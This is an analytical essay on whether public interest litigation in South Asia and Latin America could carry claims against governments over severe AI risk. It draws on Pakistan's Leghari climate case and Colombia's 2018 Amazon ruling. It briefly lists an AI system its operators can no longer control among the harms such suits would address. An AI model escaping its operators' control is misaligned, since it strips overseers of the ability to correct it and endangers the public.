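# Public interest litigation in South Asia and Latin America as a route for AI risk claims

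## What is public interest litigation, and what would an AI risk claim ask for?

Public interest litigation is a suit that someone brings on behalf of the public, or of a group, without having to show personal harm. Indian judges developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed it in 1988. Colombia achieved something similar through its 1991 constitution, which gave every person the *tutela*, a fast action for protecting fundamental rights. Courts have used these procedures to hear complaints from prisoners, bonded labourers and people living near polluting factories, and more recently from people who argue that their government is doing too little about climate change.

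The procedures used in the climate suits might also serve people worried about artificial intelligence (AI). A claim that a government has left its population exposed to severe harm from AI systems would raise the same difficulties as a climate claim. The harm would fall on nearly everyone, much of it lies in the future, private firms would cause a good part of it, and the complaint against the state is that officials did nothing.

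### The ordinary constitutional suit

In an ordinary constitutional suit, one person complains of one wrong the state has done them, such as holding them without charge or cancelling their licence. Their petition names the right infringed, the official and the act. The government files a reply, both sides argue, and the judge decides whether the act was lawful. If it wasn't, the judge issues an order, and the case is over.

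Lawyers in countries with a British legal inheritance often call these orders writs and still use their Latin names. *Habeas corpus* brings a detained person before the judge, *certiorari* quashes a decision, and *mandamus* makes a public body perform an existing legal duty. Pakistan's constitution keeps these powers without using the Latin names, according to *Jurisdiction*, the Balochistan High Court's account of its own powers.

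Standing is the rule that decides who may bring a claim. In *S.P. Gupta v Union of India*, decided in 1981, the Supreme Court of India (1982) set out the traditional rule before replacing it. Under that rule, a court helps only a person who has suffered, or is likely to suffer, a legal injury through the violation of their own right. The injury may be to property, body, mind or reputation. The rule suits a private dispute, where one party holds a right, the other owes the matching duty, and the matter concerns nobody else. It suits a case about a polluted river much less well, because the pollution can affect many people.

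### What the Indian judges relaxed

The change gathered pace after the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and jailed its opponents. In *State of Uttaranchal Versus Balwant Singh Chaufal & Others*, a 2010 judgment that looks back over the whole development, the Supreme Court of India explained the change by pointing to the poverty, illiteracy and discrimination that had kept a very large part of society out of court. *The Public Interest in India*, an article in the journal *Diogenes*, argues that these suits also let the court build up its own authority as guardian of the public welfare.

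*S.P. Gupta*, the case that settled the new rule on standing, was about the appointment of judges, not the poor. The law minister had sent a circular asking additional judges, who held short-term appointments, to consent to permanent posts in High Courts outside their own states. A second petition concerned three additional judges whom the government had reappointed for only three months, according to the Asian Development Bank's *SP Gupta vs. Union of India, AIR 1982 SC 149*. Practising lawyers brought the challenge. They had not been moved or dismissed themselves, so on a strict view of the old rule they had no standing.

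The court heard them anyway. Justice P. N. Bhagwati's new rule lets any member of the public apply on behalf of a person or "determinate class of persons" who has suffered a legal wrong or faces one. That person or class must be unable to come to court because of poverty, helplessness, disability or social disadvantage.

The lawyers did not quite fit this rule, since High Court judges are not a helpless class. The court granted them standing because it considered advocates "vitally interested" in an independent judiciary. *S.P. Gupta* therefore supports both petitioners who speak for people who cannot sue and petitioners who speak for an interest that a profession or a whole public shares. A petition about AI risk would mostly be of the second kind, because a whole population is not a class too poor to sue, although a petitioner might argue something similar about children or people not yet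 born. Environmental cases support this kind of petition. In a 1990 ruling, the Indian court said that every citizen may come to it when anyone's unlawful conduct endangers the quality of life. Judges have since added checks on petitioners' good faith, as Chambers and Partners' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) notes.

The judges also began to treat letters, postcards and telegrams as formal petitions. In 1980 they accepted a prisoner's telegram complaining of handcuffs, and a few years later a letter from two law professors about conditions in a home for women in Agra. They once acted on an *Indian Express* item about construction workers.

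Then the judges loosened the adversarial procedure, in which each side proves its own case and the judge picks a winner. By 1982 the Supreme Court of India had described public interest litigation as a "cooperative or collaborative effort" by the petitioner, the state and the judiciary. In 1984 it added that a government facing allegations of bonded labour should welcome an inquiry rather than begin with technical objections. Under this approach the court can gather facts itself, because someone who has written a letter cannot prove what goes on inside a jail. When the court heard that prisoners awaiting trial in Bhagalpur had been blinded with needles and acid, it sent two of its own officials to look. It also appointed a committee of experts to report on a mental hospital in Delhi. This practice developed into the court-appointed commission, a body of officials and outside experts that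 a judge creates to find facts or monitor compliance. For AI claims, court-led fact-finding may matter more than easy standing, because ordinary citizens cannot see what a ministry knows about the risk, let alone a company.

The last rule that judges relaxed was that an order ends the case. A judge who issues a continuing mandamus keeps the order open and holds further hearings until satisfied that the public body has complied. India's Supreme Court has a regular forest bench that works in roughly this way. The constitution does not mention this device, and its drafters came close to ruling it out. *Article 32*, a page on the provision's drafting history, recounts that in December 1948 one member of the Constituent Assembly wanted to remove the list of named writs so that judges could develop new ones. He was told that the existing writs could hardly be improved. By 1987 the court was claiming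 a power to "forge new remedies".

### The constitutional provisions

Public interest litigation in India rests on two articles of the constitution. Article 32 guarantees the right to go straight to the Supreme Court to enforce fundamental rights. Article 226 lets the High Courts, which sit below the Supreme Court, enforce those rights and also remedy ordinary legal wrongs. Neither article mentions public interest litigation. According to Chambers and Partners, it developed entirely from judges' interpretation of the two articles. Judges could therefore narrow it without legislation.

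Pakistan's provisions, described here as they stood in 2015, differ more sharply from each other. Amendments in 2024 and 2025 have since changed the courts' powers. Under Article 184(3), whose wording *A Concoction of Powers* reproduces, the Supreme Court could act if it considered that a case raised a question of public importance about fundamental rights. In *Miss Benazir Bhutto versus Federation of Pakistan and another* (1988), an opposition leader challenged a law that would shut unregistered parties out of politics. The Court called Article 184(3) "open-ended" because it doesn't specify who may sue or by what kind of proceeding. It concluded that anyone acting in good faith could sue on behalf of a group unable to do so. It also held that a question has public importance if it affects an entire community, as a question about severe AI harm plainly would.

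The judges also rejected the objection that the dispute was hypothetical because no official had yet applied the law. This helps an AI claimant less than it seems to, because Bhutto could point to a statute whose existence harmed her party, whereas an AI claimant would usually be objecting to the lack of a statute.

High Courts in Pakistan act under Article 199, whose wording is tighter. *The Constitution of Pakistan* requires an "aggrieved" party or person for most orders, and the court must be satisfied that the law provides no other adequate remedy. Yet the country's best-known climate case, *Ashgar Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan* (2015), was brought in the Lahore High Court by a farmer complaining about national climate policy. The judge's first substantive order describes the suit as public interest litigation and goes directly to the merits without discussing whether the farmer was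 aggrieved.

Colombia splits the work between two actions. The tutela protects fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. The popular action protects collective rights, such as the right to a healthy environment, which the community holds in common. A suit about harm to everybody looks like a popular action, and a lower court in Bogotá rejected a tutela against Amazon deforestation in February 2018 for just that reason. The Supreme Court of Colombia (2018) reversed it within two months. A tutela can deal with a collective problem, on its account, if the claimant meets four conditions:

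- There is a connection between the collective right and a fundamental or individual one.
- The claimant is directly affected.
- The violation is fully proved and not hypothetical.
- The order that the claimant seeks would restore individual rights, not collective ones.

The court found that the young people who had sued over deforestation met these conditions because life, health and human dignity depend on the ecosystem. Someone bringing an AI risk claim could probably show the connection to individual rights, since mass death clearly violates them. The requirement of full proof would be harder to meet because the worst of the harm has not happened.

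### From a right to life to a duty to act

Constitutions tend to word the right to life as a restraint on the state. Article 21 of India's constitution, for example, bars the state from depriving anyone of life or personal liberty "except according to procedure established by law". On a literal reading, a government cannot breach it by doing nothing. Someone bringing an AI risk claim therefore needs a positive duty, which requires the state to act to protect a right as well as to refrain from violating it.

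Indian judges first broadened the constitutional right to "life", which by 1991 included pollution-free water and air. On this reading, a private factory that pollutes the air can impair the right, and a state that tolerates the factory is failing to protect it. The Supreme Court could order the state to act, or act itself. In 1985 it closed limestone quarries in the Doon Valley, accepting that the owners would suffer hardship so that other people's right to a healthy environment could be protected. Where no legislation existed, it sometimes wrote its own rules, as it did in 1997 to protect women at work. *The Public Interest in India* says that such decisions almost rewrote parts of the constitution, which anyone who thinks elected bodies should write constitutions will take as a criticism.

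The most useful precedent for AI may be a case about school safety. After a fire at a private school in Tamil Nadu killed 93 children, the Supreme Court of India held in 2009 that every child has a right to education free from fear for their safety, and it told the government to apply the national building code to schools. The state did not start the fire, but it had let a private school run without minimum safety standards, and the remedy was to impose those standards on every such institution to prevent another fire. An AI claimant would want a very similar remedy, but may have no past disaster to point to and no existing safety code for the court to apply.

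Courts in Pakistan and Colombia used similar reasoning to find that the state has positive duties. In *Leghari*, the Lahore High Court held that the state's "delay and lethargy" in carrying out its own climate framework violated citizens' fundamental rights. It read two environmental principles into those rights, and both recur in arguments about AI. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm. Intergenerational equity requires the present generation not to burden later ones unfairly. The Supreme Court of Colombia relied on the same two principles in 2018.

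### The AI risk claim

An AI risk claim is a suit arguing that a state breached its duties by failing to protect people from severe, widespread harm caused by AI systems. Examples of such harm would be an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that cuts off hospitals and electricity across a country, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. The defendant is the state, in practice a list of ministries and regulators. The breach is that the government passed no law, made no agency responsible for the risk, or announced a policy and did not carry it out.

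The claimant would ask the court to order a plan, a regulator or an inquiry, and some of these are easier to get than others. Indian judges have been setting up inquiries since the early 1980s. An order to produce a plan leaves its content to the government. A regulator needs money and usually a statute, and the state will argue that whether to create one falls within the policy domain, the matters that courts leave to government or parliament because they call for expertise or political choice.

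These claims depend heavily on whether the government has already made a commitment. In *Leghari*, the petitioner could hold officials to a 2012 national climate policy and a framework for carrying it out, so the judge did not have to decide what a good climate policy looks like. Citizens could use a published AI strategy with safety commitments in the same way. Where there is no strategy, the claimant must derive the duty from the right to life alone, and the judge must either invent the standard or order someone else to write it.

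In a suit against a company, by contrast, the court decides whether the firm's product injured a particular person, and the usual remedy is compensation. The two kinds of case can overlap. After a leak of oleum gas in Delhi, the Supreme Court of India used a public interest case to declare hazardous enterprises absolutely liable for the harm they cause, and directed the local legal aid board to sue for the victims' compensation in the appropriate court. In Pakistan, Daily Times' *Petitions against anyone for enforcement of basic rights maintainable, rules FCC* (2026) reports a ruling by the new Federal Constitutional Court that High Courts may direct "any person", institution or regulator to respect fundamental rights. A petitioner there might well name a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable current AI models) alongside a ministry. But no company can supply a national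 plan or a regulator, so the state remains the main defendant.

When someone challenges a government's own algorithm, such as software that flags welfare claimants for fraud or matches faces in a crowd, the state has acted, the people affected are often identifiable, and the judge can tell the state to stop. The old negative reading of rights, as limits on what the state may do, is enough. An AI risk claimant has no state act to complain of, so the claim relies heavily on the state's positive duty to act.

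Such a claim has to pass four tests, and a petitioner can do well on one and fail the next.

1. Getting into court: the petitioner needs standing, a procedure that fits harm to everybody, and judges who will hear the case now and not after the damage.
2. Proving the risk: the judges must accept that the danger is real enough to engage the right to life, although experts disagree about it and much of the evidence sits with companies.
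3. Obtaining an order: the court must find that inaction breached a duty, and then tell the government to do something specific without taking over the policy domain.
4. Having it obeyed: officials must carry the order out, which may take years and outlast the judge who made it. In *Leghari* the government already had a written framework, and a senior official of its own climate ministry told the court that most departments had not responded well to reminders about it.

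## What did Pakistan's Leghari case order, and what came of it?

Asghar Leghari was a farmer and trained lawyer whose family made its living from agriculture in a water-scarce district of southern Punjab. He sued the federal and provincial governments in August 2015, fearing that he could not keep farming unless officials conserved water or moved farmers to heat-tolerant crops.

The government's National Climate Change Policy of 2012 had already set out the threats from floods, droughts and shrinking glaciers, and a framework for 2014 to 2030 broke the policy into several hundred actions. Officials had two years to finish the priority actions and five, ten or twenty years for the others. Leghari complained that nobody was carrying out the policy, and did not ask for a better one.

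### The first two weeks

Leghari filed his petition on 29 August, according to *Judicial Commission on Climate Change in Pakistan* by Parvez Hassan, a veteran environmental lawyer who would soon run the commission in the case. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah heard the petition on 31 August and sent notices to the departments concerned. On 4 September officials from about twenty federal and provincial bodies appeared before him. A joint secretary from the Ministry of Climate Change told him that the framework contained 734 actions, of which 232 were priority items due by 2016. Officials responsible for irrigation, agriculture, forests and disaster management could not show that they had seriously started on theirs and asked for time to file a detailed reply.

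Shah did not wait for the reply. That same day, six days after Leghari filed, the Lahore High Court held that the state's delay had breached citizens' fundamental rights, and it gave three directions:

- Each department had to nominate a "focal person" to work with the climate ministry and assist the court.
- Each had to list the priority actions that it could finish by 31 December 2015.
- The court wanted names and terms of reference for a climate change commission by the next hearing.

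The Lahore High Court then supervised the case in very close detail. When the joint secretary said the government had just transferred him to Balochistan, Shah objected that losing an official with four years' experience could affect people's rights, and told the government's lawyer to raise this with the division that handles postings. Two ministries sent nobody to the next hearing, on 14 September, so the court ordered senior officials from both to come and explain. When a forestry official complained that his department was getting no help with training, Shah told the climate ministry to arrange some before the following hearing.

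Much of a continuing mandamus consists of work like this rather than major constitutional law. Departments that had disregarded the climate ministry's reminders in May and June had to answer to a judge in September. The case also involved the judge deeply in the running of the civil service, and it took 28 hearing dates over two and a half years.

### Why the delay was unconstitutional

Article 9 of Pakistan's constitution protects life, which the Supreme Court had read in *Shehla Zia v WAPDA* (1994) to include a healthy environment, and Article 14 protects dignity. Shah read both articles together with the constitution's commitments to democracy, equality and social justice, and concluded that they take in the main principles of international environmental law, including precaution and fairness between generations. Floods and droughts were already putting water and food at risk, and he reasoned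 that the government was violating rights by not following its own plan for dealing with this.

Shah's argument left open several questions that an AI claimant would probably have to answer. He made no finding about how likely or severe any particular harm was. He did not examine whether Leghari's own farm had suffered, whether the framework's measures would work, or what else the money might have paid for. He could skip these questions because the government agreed with Leghari about the danger. Its own policy listed the threats, and its official described Pakistan in court as a victim of climate change.

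The framework's drafters called their plan a "living document" because they did not know the timing or exact size of many of the effects, but they still set deadlines. A government that has published nothing comparable about AI would not have made these concessions, and its lawyers would dispute the evidence.

### Adapting to harm that comes from abroad

The more original reasoning came at the end of the case, in the Lahore High Court's *Asghar Leghari Versus Federation of Pakistan* (2018). Shah, by then the court's chief justice, wrote that Pakistan's earlier environmental cases concerned local problems such as dirty air, deforestation and urban planning, where a judge could penalise, move or shut down the polluter. On climate change he asked, "Who is to be penalized and who is to be restrained?" The polluter is hard to identify, and most of the candidates are outside the country.

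He saw two possible remedies. Mitigation limits climate change itself, mainly by cutting emissions. Adaptation prepares people, farms and infrastructure for a changed climate. He considered adaptation "largely the way forward" for Pakistan, which emits little but is badly affected by climate change.

This choice determines who has to be in court. A judge who wants to stop pollution can address one factory, but adaptation depends on all the officials who manage water, health, food supplies, building approvals and disaster warnings. Shah thought the court's job in such a case was to help build the country's capacity by bringing them together. He called this climate justice, to distinguish it from the older environmental justice of penalties and closures.

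The argument should appeal to judges elsewhere because it answers the objection that a court can do nothing about harm that foreigners cause. It was also cautious, since the drafters of the 2012 policy had already called adaptation the more pressing task and Shah was holding the government to its own priority.

But some polluters are in Pakistan, and a few months after *Leghari*, a seven-year-old named Rabab Ali brought a petition that challenged, among other things, the government's plans to develop coal fields in the Thar Desert. Minahil Wahid writes in *Rethinking Climate Litigation in Pakistan* that the case is still undecided. After ten years, no judge has ruled on whether the government must give up the coal plans, whereas Shah took six days to order it to carry out its own climate plan.

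### The commission

Shah created the Climate Change Commission under Order 26 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which courts ordinarily use to send someone to take evidence or inspect a site. He gave the commission a much larger job, the "effective implementation" of the policy and the framework.

The commission had 21 members, 14 of them government officials. Twelve of the officials were senior staff of federal and Punjab departments, one was a provincial law officer, and one came from the climate ministry to serve as secretary. Four members came from environmental organisations and think tanks, including the WWF. The other three were lawyers in private practice: Saima Amin Khawaja, Leghari's counsel Mansoor Usman Awan, and Hassan, who chaired the commission.

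Five members, including the chair, made a quorum, so the commission could meet even if most departments stayed away. It could co-opt experts and write to any department for help, and Shah ordered the departments to provide it. The commission could not punish anyone or issue binding instructions, so if a department refused, it had to go back to the court. The climate ministry, one of the bodies under supervision, housed the secretariat and paid its expenses.

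The people at the centre of the case knew each other well. Shah recalls in his preface to Hassan's *Resolving Environmental Disputes in Pakistan* (2018) that the two had served together on earlier court-appointed bodies on clean air and solid waste. Leghari had studied at a law school that Hassan helped to establish and fund. There is no sign of bad faith in this, and the trust between them probably made the work easier. But these ties make the arrangement harder to copy, because a judge who takes on an AI case won't necessarily know a respected lawyer with decades of experience on court commissions who will work unpaid.

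The commission split into six committees, on water, agriculture, forestry and wildlife, coasts, disasters and energy. Its first full report, in January 2016, made 16 recommendations, all by consensus. Hassan viewed the partial progress positively but named money as the biggest obstacle, warning that many of the priority actions would become a wish list without a budget. The court then asked the commission to work out a timetable for the five-year actions as well.

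By February 2017 the commission had helped departments in Punjab choose 15 "climate smart" projects, and the provincial planning department had put 13 of them into its 2016–17 development programme. The commission had also found that officials had no shared definition of a climate-smart project, so it wrote a guide for them. It admitted that the 13 projects made up a tiny share of the development budget.

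Because the commission included members of the government, Shah then made its 2017 recommendations part of his judgment and directed the federal and provincial departments to carry them out. This was an ingenious way round the objection that judges should not make policy, since officials had helped to write the recommendations. But a body working by consensus is unlikely to recommend anything that its official members strongly oppose.

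### The 66 per cent figure

Most accounts of *Leghari* include the claim that the commission got 66 per cent of the priority actions implemented. The number comes from the commission's last report, dated 24 January 2018, which Shah reproduced in his judgment. According to that report, the framework has 735 actions, 242 of them priority actions, slightly more than the joint secretary counted in 2015.

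| Priority actions | Number | Share of 242 |
|---|---|---|
| In the framework | 242 | 100% |
| Covered by the working groups' reports | 188 | 78% |
| "Addressed", according to the summary table | 160 | 66% |
| Showing progress, according to the text of the same report | 144 | 60% |
| With a completion report | 0 | 0% |

The 66 per cent is 160 divided by 242, and the 160 are actions on which a working group reported some progress. The commission wrote that this progress was uneven, that many actions would need more time and resources, and that no completion report "was requested/submitted" for any of them. It also wrote that the working groups had addressed no additional priority areas since the previous report, so the rise from 144 to 160 is hard to explain. Another table sorts the actions by type, but its entries add up to 211, more than the working groups covered in total. Only 48 of them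 are for infrastructure or technology, and the rest are for research, policy, training, awareness and similar work.

Shah nevertheless wrote that 66.11 per cent of the priority items "have been completed" and had been "successfully implemented". The commission's report doesn't support either statement. Some of the actions probably were complete, since Hassan had written earlier that many were, but nobody counted them, so the true figure could be anywhere from a handful to 160. Nobody estimated how much the departments would have done without the case, either.

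The cooperative procedure may explain why the error survived. The chair submitted the report on the last day of hearings and told the court that the commission had achieved its goals. The officials had reason to accept a good result, and Leghari's lawyer sat on the commission. In an ordinary suit, an opponent would have asked what "addressed" meant. Other organisations then repeated the number, and ESCR-Net (2023), a network of human rights groups, published it as the share of actions "implemented".

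### After the judge let go

Shah dissolved the commission on 25 January 2018, as its chair, Hassan, had proposed, while acknowledging that the governments still had to implement the framework. He declined to close the petition formally and set up a six-member Standing Committee on Climate Change that could ask the court to revive it. Hassan chaired this committee too, and three of the other five members were officials. Leghari's lawyer was not a member. Shah told the governments to consider the committee's suggestions, but he gave it no budget or secretariat and set no reporting dates or further hearing.

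Little seems to have come of it. *Leghari v Federation of Pakistan (Lahore High Court, 2015)*, an entry in the climate rulings tracker of the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, found limited public evidence that the committee did anything. Ahmad Rafay Alam, a Lahore environmental lawyer, said in Dialogue Earth's *Courts or policies* (2022) that officials had acted on the commission's initiatives only while it was sitting and Shah was hearing the case. Alam admires the judgment and has written with Hassan about court commissions, so his criticism doesn't come from hostility to the case. He added that the climate policy the commission drafted for Punjab was still a draft, though it had been awaiting the provincial cabinet's approval in January 2018.

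Results were better on water. In April 2018, three months after the case ended, Pakistan's federal and provincial governments approved a National Water Policy, and Punjab passed a Water Act in December 2019. The case probably sped up the national policy, but a draft already existed when Leghari sued, since the framework listed getting it approved as a task for officials. The court asked the commission to help advance the draft, and in August 2017 the council that coordinates the federation and the provinces sent it back for re-examination. The commission also produced a draft water policy for Punjab, which may have contributed to the Act, but the judgment does not mention a draft Act. International IDEA credits the commission with the first drafts of both the national policy and the Act, which is more than the judgment supports.

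#### Did the case produce the Climate Change Act?

Parliament passed the Pakistan Climate Change Act in 2017, while the case was running. According to ADB's *Pakistan Climate Change Act 2017*, the Act provides for a supervisory council, an authority to draw up policies and projects, and a fund to pay for them. The timing suggests a connection, and several members of the commission had wanted a national climate authority.

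There are good reasons to doubt that the case led to the Act, though. Hassan recorded that the commission decided not to recommend an authority because a 2010 constitutional amendment had given environmental matters to the provinces. According to The Express Tribune, the Act's main objective was to meet Pakistan's obligations under international climate conventions, which the country had regardless of Leghari. Shah himself wrote only that the government had promulgated the Act while the petition was pending. The case may have made officials more receptive to a climate law, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the Act.

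The government neglected the Act much as it had the framework. Five years later it had set up neither the authority nor the fund, and in December 2022 a group of public interest lawyers petitioned the Supreme Court, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Public Interest Law Association of Pakistan v. Federation of Pakistan*. In 2024 a bench that included Shah, who had since joined that court, gave the government two weeks to establish the authority, according to Dawn's *Govt asked to set up climate authority within a fortnight*. The judges also remarked that the government appeared to have no policy on climate change and that nobody had acted, according to The Friday Times' *Govt Has No Plan, Allocated No Funds To Tackle Climate Change*. Their remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that officials had implemented two-thirds of the framework's urgent items six years before.

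The government then announced the authority but did not staff it. In March 2025 a Supreme Court judge complained that the authority still had no chairman or rules and compared the government's pace to a tortoise's, according to Dawn's *Delay in naming climate authority chief irks SC constitutional bench* (2025). On 22 September 2026, more than nine years after the Act, the prime minister appointed a chairperson on a two-year contract, according to Geo News' *Hamza Farrukh appointed PCCA chairperson on two-year contract* (2026).

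#### Was the ruling "implemented"?

International IDEA lists *Leghari* as "implemented" because the governments engaged with the court and took several measures through the commission. That is fair for the procedural orders, since the departments named their focal persons, sent officials to the commission and reported to the judge. The label is too generous if it means that the governments carried out the framework, which Leghari sued to make them do and which Shah said in his last judgment they still had to do.

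Leghari claims modest results for his case. In a statement on a page from his old law school (SAHSOL, *Asghar Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan quoted at International Court of Justice*), he writes that it "nudged" the government to complete priority actions and achieved his main aim of making climate change part of officials' vocabulary. He told a webinar that judgments last only if politicians and the public sustain them, according to a summary by the International Bar Association (IBA, 2025).

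Other critics think the method may do some damage. *From Shehla Zia to Asghar Leghari (2020)*, a chapter on Pakistan's environmental case law, argues that court commissions are one reason these rulings have changed little in practice, and that judges who do this work may stunt the executive's own ability to develop and enforce environmental law. Leghari has also worried that commissions could get in the way of administrative agencies and lower courts, according to a summary of one of his talks by the Nicholas Institute, an environmental policy centre at Duke University. Hassan's answer, in Dawn's *Green precedents* (2024), is that judges mostly step in where governments have already failed. That was plainly true in September 2015, when the departments had almost nothing to show the court. The critics have stronger evidence from after January 2018, when the commission was gone and the departments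 did not continue the work on their own.

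## What did Colombia's 2018 Amazon ruling order, and what came of it?

Like Asghar Leghari, the young Colombians who sued over the Amazon sought to hold their government to a commitment it had already made. Theirs was a single target of zero net deforestation (clearing minus regrowth) in the Colombian Amazon by 2020. By the government's count, the region lost 56,952 hectares of forest in 2015 and 70,074 in 2016.

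Dejusticia, a legal research and advocacy centre in Bogotá, organised the case for 25 plaintiffs aged 7 to 25. They argued that clearing the forest disrupts the water supply of the cities where they lived and releases carbon that warms the whole country. They also used their ages to argue that the national climate forecast would affect them personally. With a life expectancy of about 78, they expected to spend their adult lives between 2041 and 2070 and to be old after that. IDEAM, the state institute that monitors climate and forests, projected that Colombia would be 1.6°C warmer in the earlier period and 2.14°C warmer in the later one.

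A Bogotá tribunal dismissed their tutela on 12 February 2018. It held that the popular action, the procedure for collective rights, could also protect the plaintiffs' fundamental rights, despite the urgency of the problem and the complexity of the measures. It also found that they had not proved irreparable harm. Colombia's Supreme Court reversed the decision on 5 April in *STC4360-2018* (2018), with three of the seven judges dissenting.

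### How a harm to everyone became a harm to individuals

The Supreme Court found that the case met the conditions for bringing a collective problem by tutela because the plaintiffs' individual rights depend on the ecosystem. It also preferred the tutela to the popular action because the threat was urgent enough to justify the faster procedure. It added that the two procedures are hard to distinguish in practice, so fundamental rights should prevail when a judge has to choose between them.

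One of those conditions is full proof of the violation. The Spanish judgment, unlike Dejusticia's translated excerpts, adds that the right may instead be "virtually threatened", because the constitution's tutela clause covers threats as well as violations. Someone bringing an AI risk claim would therefore not have to wait for a disaster, but they would still have to prove that the threat exists.

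The claimant must also be directly affected. The judges found that deforestation directly affected the plaintiffs and also "all Colombians". This was a generous reading, since it meant that all 50 million people in the country met the condition. It is hard to see how a later court could accept this reasoning for climate change and then turn away an AI claimant merely because everyone else faces the same danger.

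### The evidence

The court found that forest loss was changing the climate in ways that harm people's health, and that it directly impaired the plaintiffs' rights to a dignified life, water and food. It relied mostly on official documents. An environment ministry strategy attributed 60 to 65 per cent of the clearing to land grabbing, 20 to 22 per cent to illicit crops and 7 to 8 per cent to illegal mining. The clearing releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate and alters rainfall, threatening water supplies.

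Each link in this chain is sound, but the judges made mistakes with the numbers. They wrote that Amazon deforestation had risen by 44 per cent between 2015 and 2016, but that was the national figure. In the Amazon it rose by 23 per cent, from 56,952 to 70,074 hectares. They also attributed IDEAM's projected warming for Colombia, up to 2.7°C by the end of the century, to emissions from Amazon deforestation. Those projections come from general climate scenarios for the country, and Colombian deforestation can account for only a small part of the warming. The court wrote as if ending deforestation would prevent the plaintiffs from facing a hotter climate in old age, which it would not.

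The judges also called the damage irreversible when they applied the precautionary principle. They cited deforestation's share of the forestry sector's emissions as evidence, but that share does not show whether the damage can be undone.

According to the judgment, the defendants did not dispute the science in their replies. The presidency said it had nothing to do with the matter, the agriculture ministry said it had no power to act, and the environment ministry described its strategies. The environmental office of the Procuraduría, the state body that oversees public officials, sided with the plaintiffs. The case is therefore weak evidence that Colombian courts can resolve a contested scientific question. A ministry that disputed an AI risk claim in detail would probably have found mistakes of this size.

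### Children, the unborn and the forest

The court allowed the twelve plaintiffs who were minors to sue without their parents, because any person may file a tutela. It stressed that they were defending their own rights and did not represent anyone else. This is narrower than the summary in ESCR-Net (2019), which describes the ruling as a finding that future generations can bring suit.

Later in the judgment, the court recognised people not yet born as holders of environmental rights, for two reasons. The first is solidarity within the human species: everyone on Earth shares its natural goods, and descendants who do not yet possess those goods are still entitled to them. The second is that nature has value in itself. The court reasoned that human beings are part of nature, so respect for oneself includes respect for nature, which future generations will also be part of. From this it derived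 a legal duty on the living to refrain from some uses of natural resources and to take care of what remains. The court supported this passage largely with works of ethics, ecology and theology.

None of this affected the result. The youngest plaintiffs would be about 60 in 2071, so a court could have protected them for the whole period without mentioning the unborn. The same would be true of most AI risk claims, since the people who fear catastrophe generally expect it within the lifetime of today's children. The rights of the unborn would matter for harm a century away. They might also matter for human extinction, but the court's reasoning doesn't cover extinction, because it is about the living conditions of later people and assumes that there will be some.

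The case became famous for declaring the Colombian Amazon a "subject of rights", which the plaintiffs had not requested. The judges were following the Constitutional Court, which had said the same of the Atrato river in 2016, in a ruling that treats nature as deserving protection for its own sake, not only for its usefulness to people. They concluded that the forest is entitled to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration by the state. But the declaration appears only in the court's reasoning, not in its formal orders, all of which could rest on the young plaintiffs' rights alone. The judges also named nobody to act on the forest's behalf.

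### The orders

The time limits ran from the day the court notified the defendants.

| Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The defendants, within their existing powers | Step up action against deforestation, including urgent complaints to the authorities | 48 hours |
| Presidency, environment ministry and agriculture ministry | Write a short-, medium- and long-term plan to counter Amazon deforestation | 4 months |
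| The same three | Draw up an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", with measures aimed at zero deforestation and lower emissions | 5 months |
| Every municipality in the Colombian Amazon | Update its land-use plan and include an action plan for zero deforestation | 5 months |
| The three regional environmental authorities | Write a plan to counter deforestation through police, judicial or administrative measures | 5 months |

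The plaintiffs, affected communities and the interested public were to take part in writing the national plan and the pact.

The orders in this table fall short of what the plaintiffs requested. They asked for a moratorium on the main activities driving deforestation until the plan was ready, a criminal investigation, and a check on whether the national parks had enough money to police their land. The court ordered none of these. The plaintiffs also wanted a plan to bring deforestation to zero by 2020. The judges treated the government's failure to reach that goal as a serious breach of its commitments, but left the date out of their orders.

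They relied heavily on that commitment, though its legal status was doubtful. The judgment presents the 2020 target as part of Colombia's commitments under the Paris Agreement, but Kristina Lyons's *Melhorar os conflitos* (2025), an anthropologist's study first published in Spanish in 2021, traces it to a joint declaration that Colombia made with Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. The court thus gave a diplomatic promise much of the force of a domestic legal duty. Governments have made similar promises about AI at international summits, and a claimant could ask a Colombian judge to treat them the same way, though most are vaguer than a percentage target with a deadline.

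Nearly everything in the table is a document, so officials could deliver a plan, a pact and a revised land-use map on time while people kept felling trees. The court would then have little ground to object except under the 48-hour order, which has no measurable standard. This is the usual drawback of leaving policy to the government. Unlike Shah in *Leghari*, the Colombian judges created no commission to monitor the work.

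### Compliance

The deadlines fell around August and September 2018, just as Iván Duque replaced Juan Manuel Santos as president. By July the environment ministry had held five workshops in five Amazon municipalities, with the plaintiffs and local communities among the participants. Duque issued a directive on 29 November, after the deadlines, assigning tasks under the ruling to particular agencies. ESCR-Net, drawing on a January 2019 email from Dejusticia, listed what was still unsettled, including the scope of the pact and whether it would be binding. It also reported that agencies the court had not named, such as the family welfare institute, had offered to help.

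César Rodríguez-Garavito, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, admitted in his 2019 commentary *Climate change and human rights* that human rights lawyers pay more attention to winning judgments than to what happens afterwards. He and the plaintiffs tried to do better and kept pressing for compliance.

The court that first hears a tutela normally enforces it. Here that was the land restitution chamber of the Bogotá tribunal, which had rejected the claim but took enforcement seriously. After a 2019 law set up a national council against deforestation, the tribunal issued an order reminding the parties that the defence ministry was also bound to help carry out the ruling. It told three remote departments to make sure that representatives of their outlying settlements attended its hearings, in Bogotá or in the departmental capital. Some of the officials and local representatives it dealt with had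 played no part in the original case.

The tribunal held another hearing on 5 June 2024, almost six years after the last deadline, and Dejusticia filed a submission on compliance in July. By then the 2020 target had long passed. The tribunal had kept the case open through two presidencies, whereas Shah's standing committee in Pakistan did not manage this for one. But the tribunal was still asking about plans that the Supreme Court had wanted within five months.

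### Soldiers, and people who had not heard of the case

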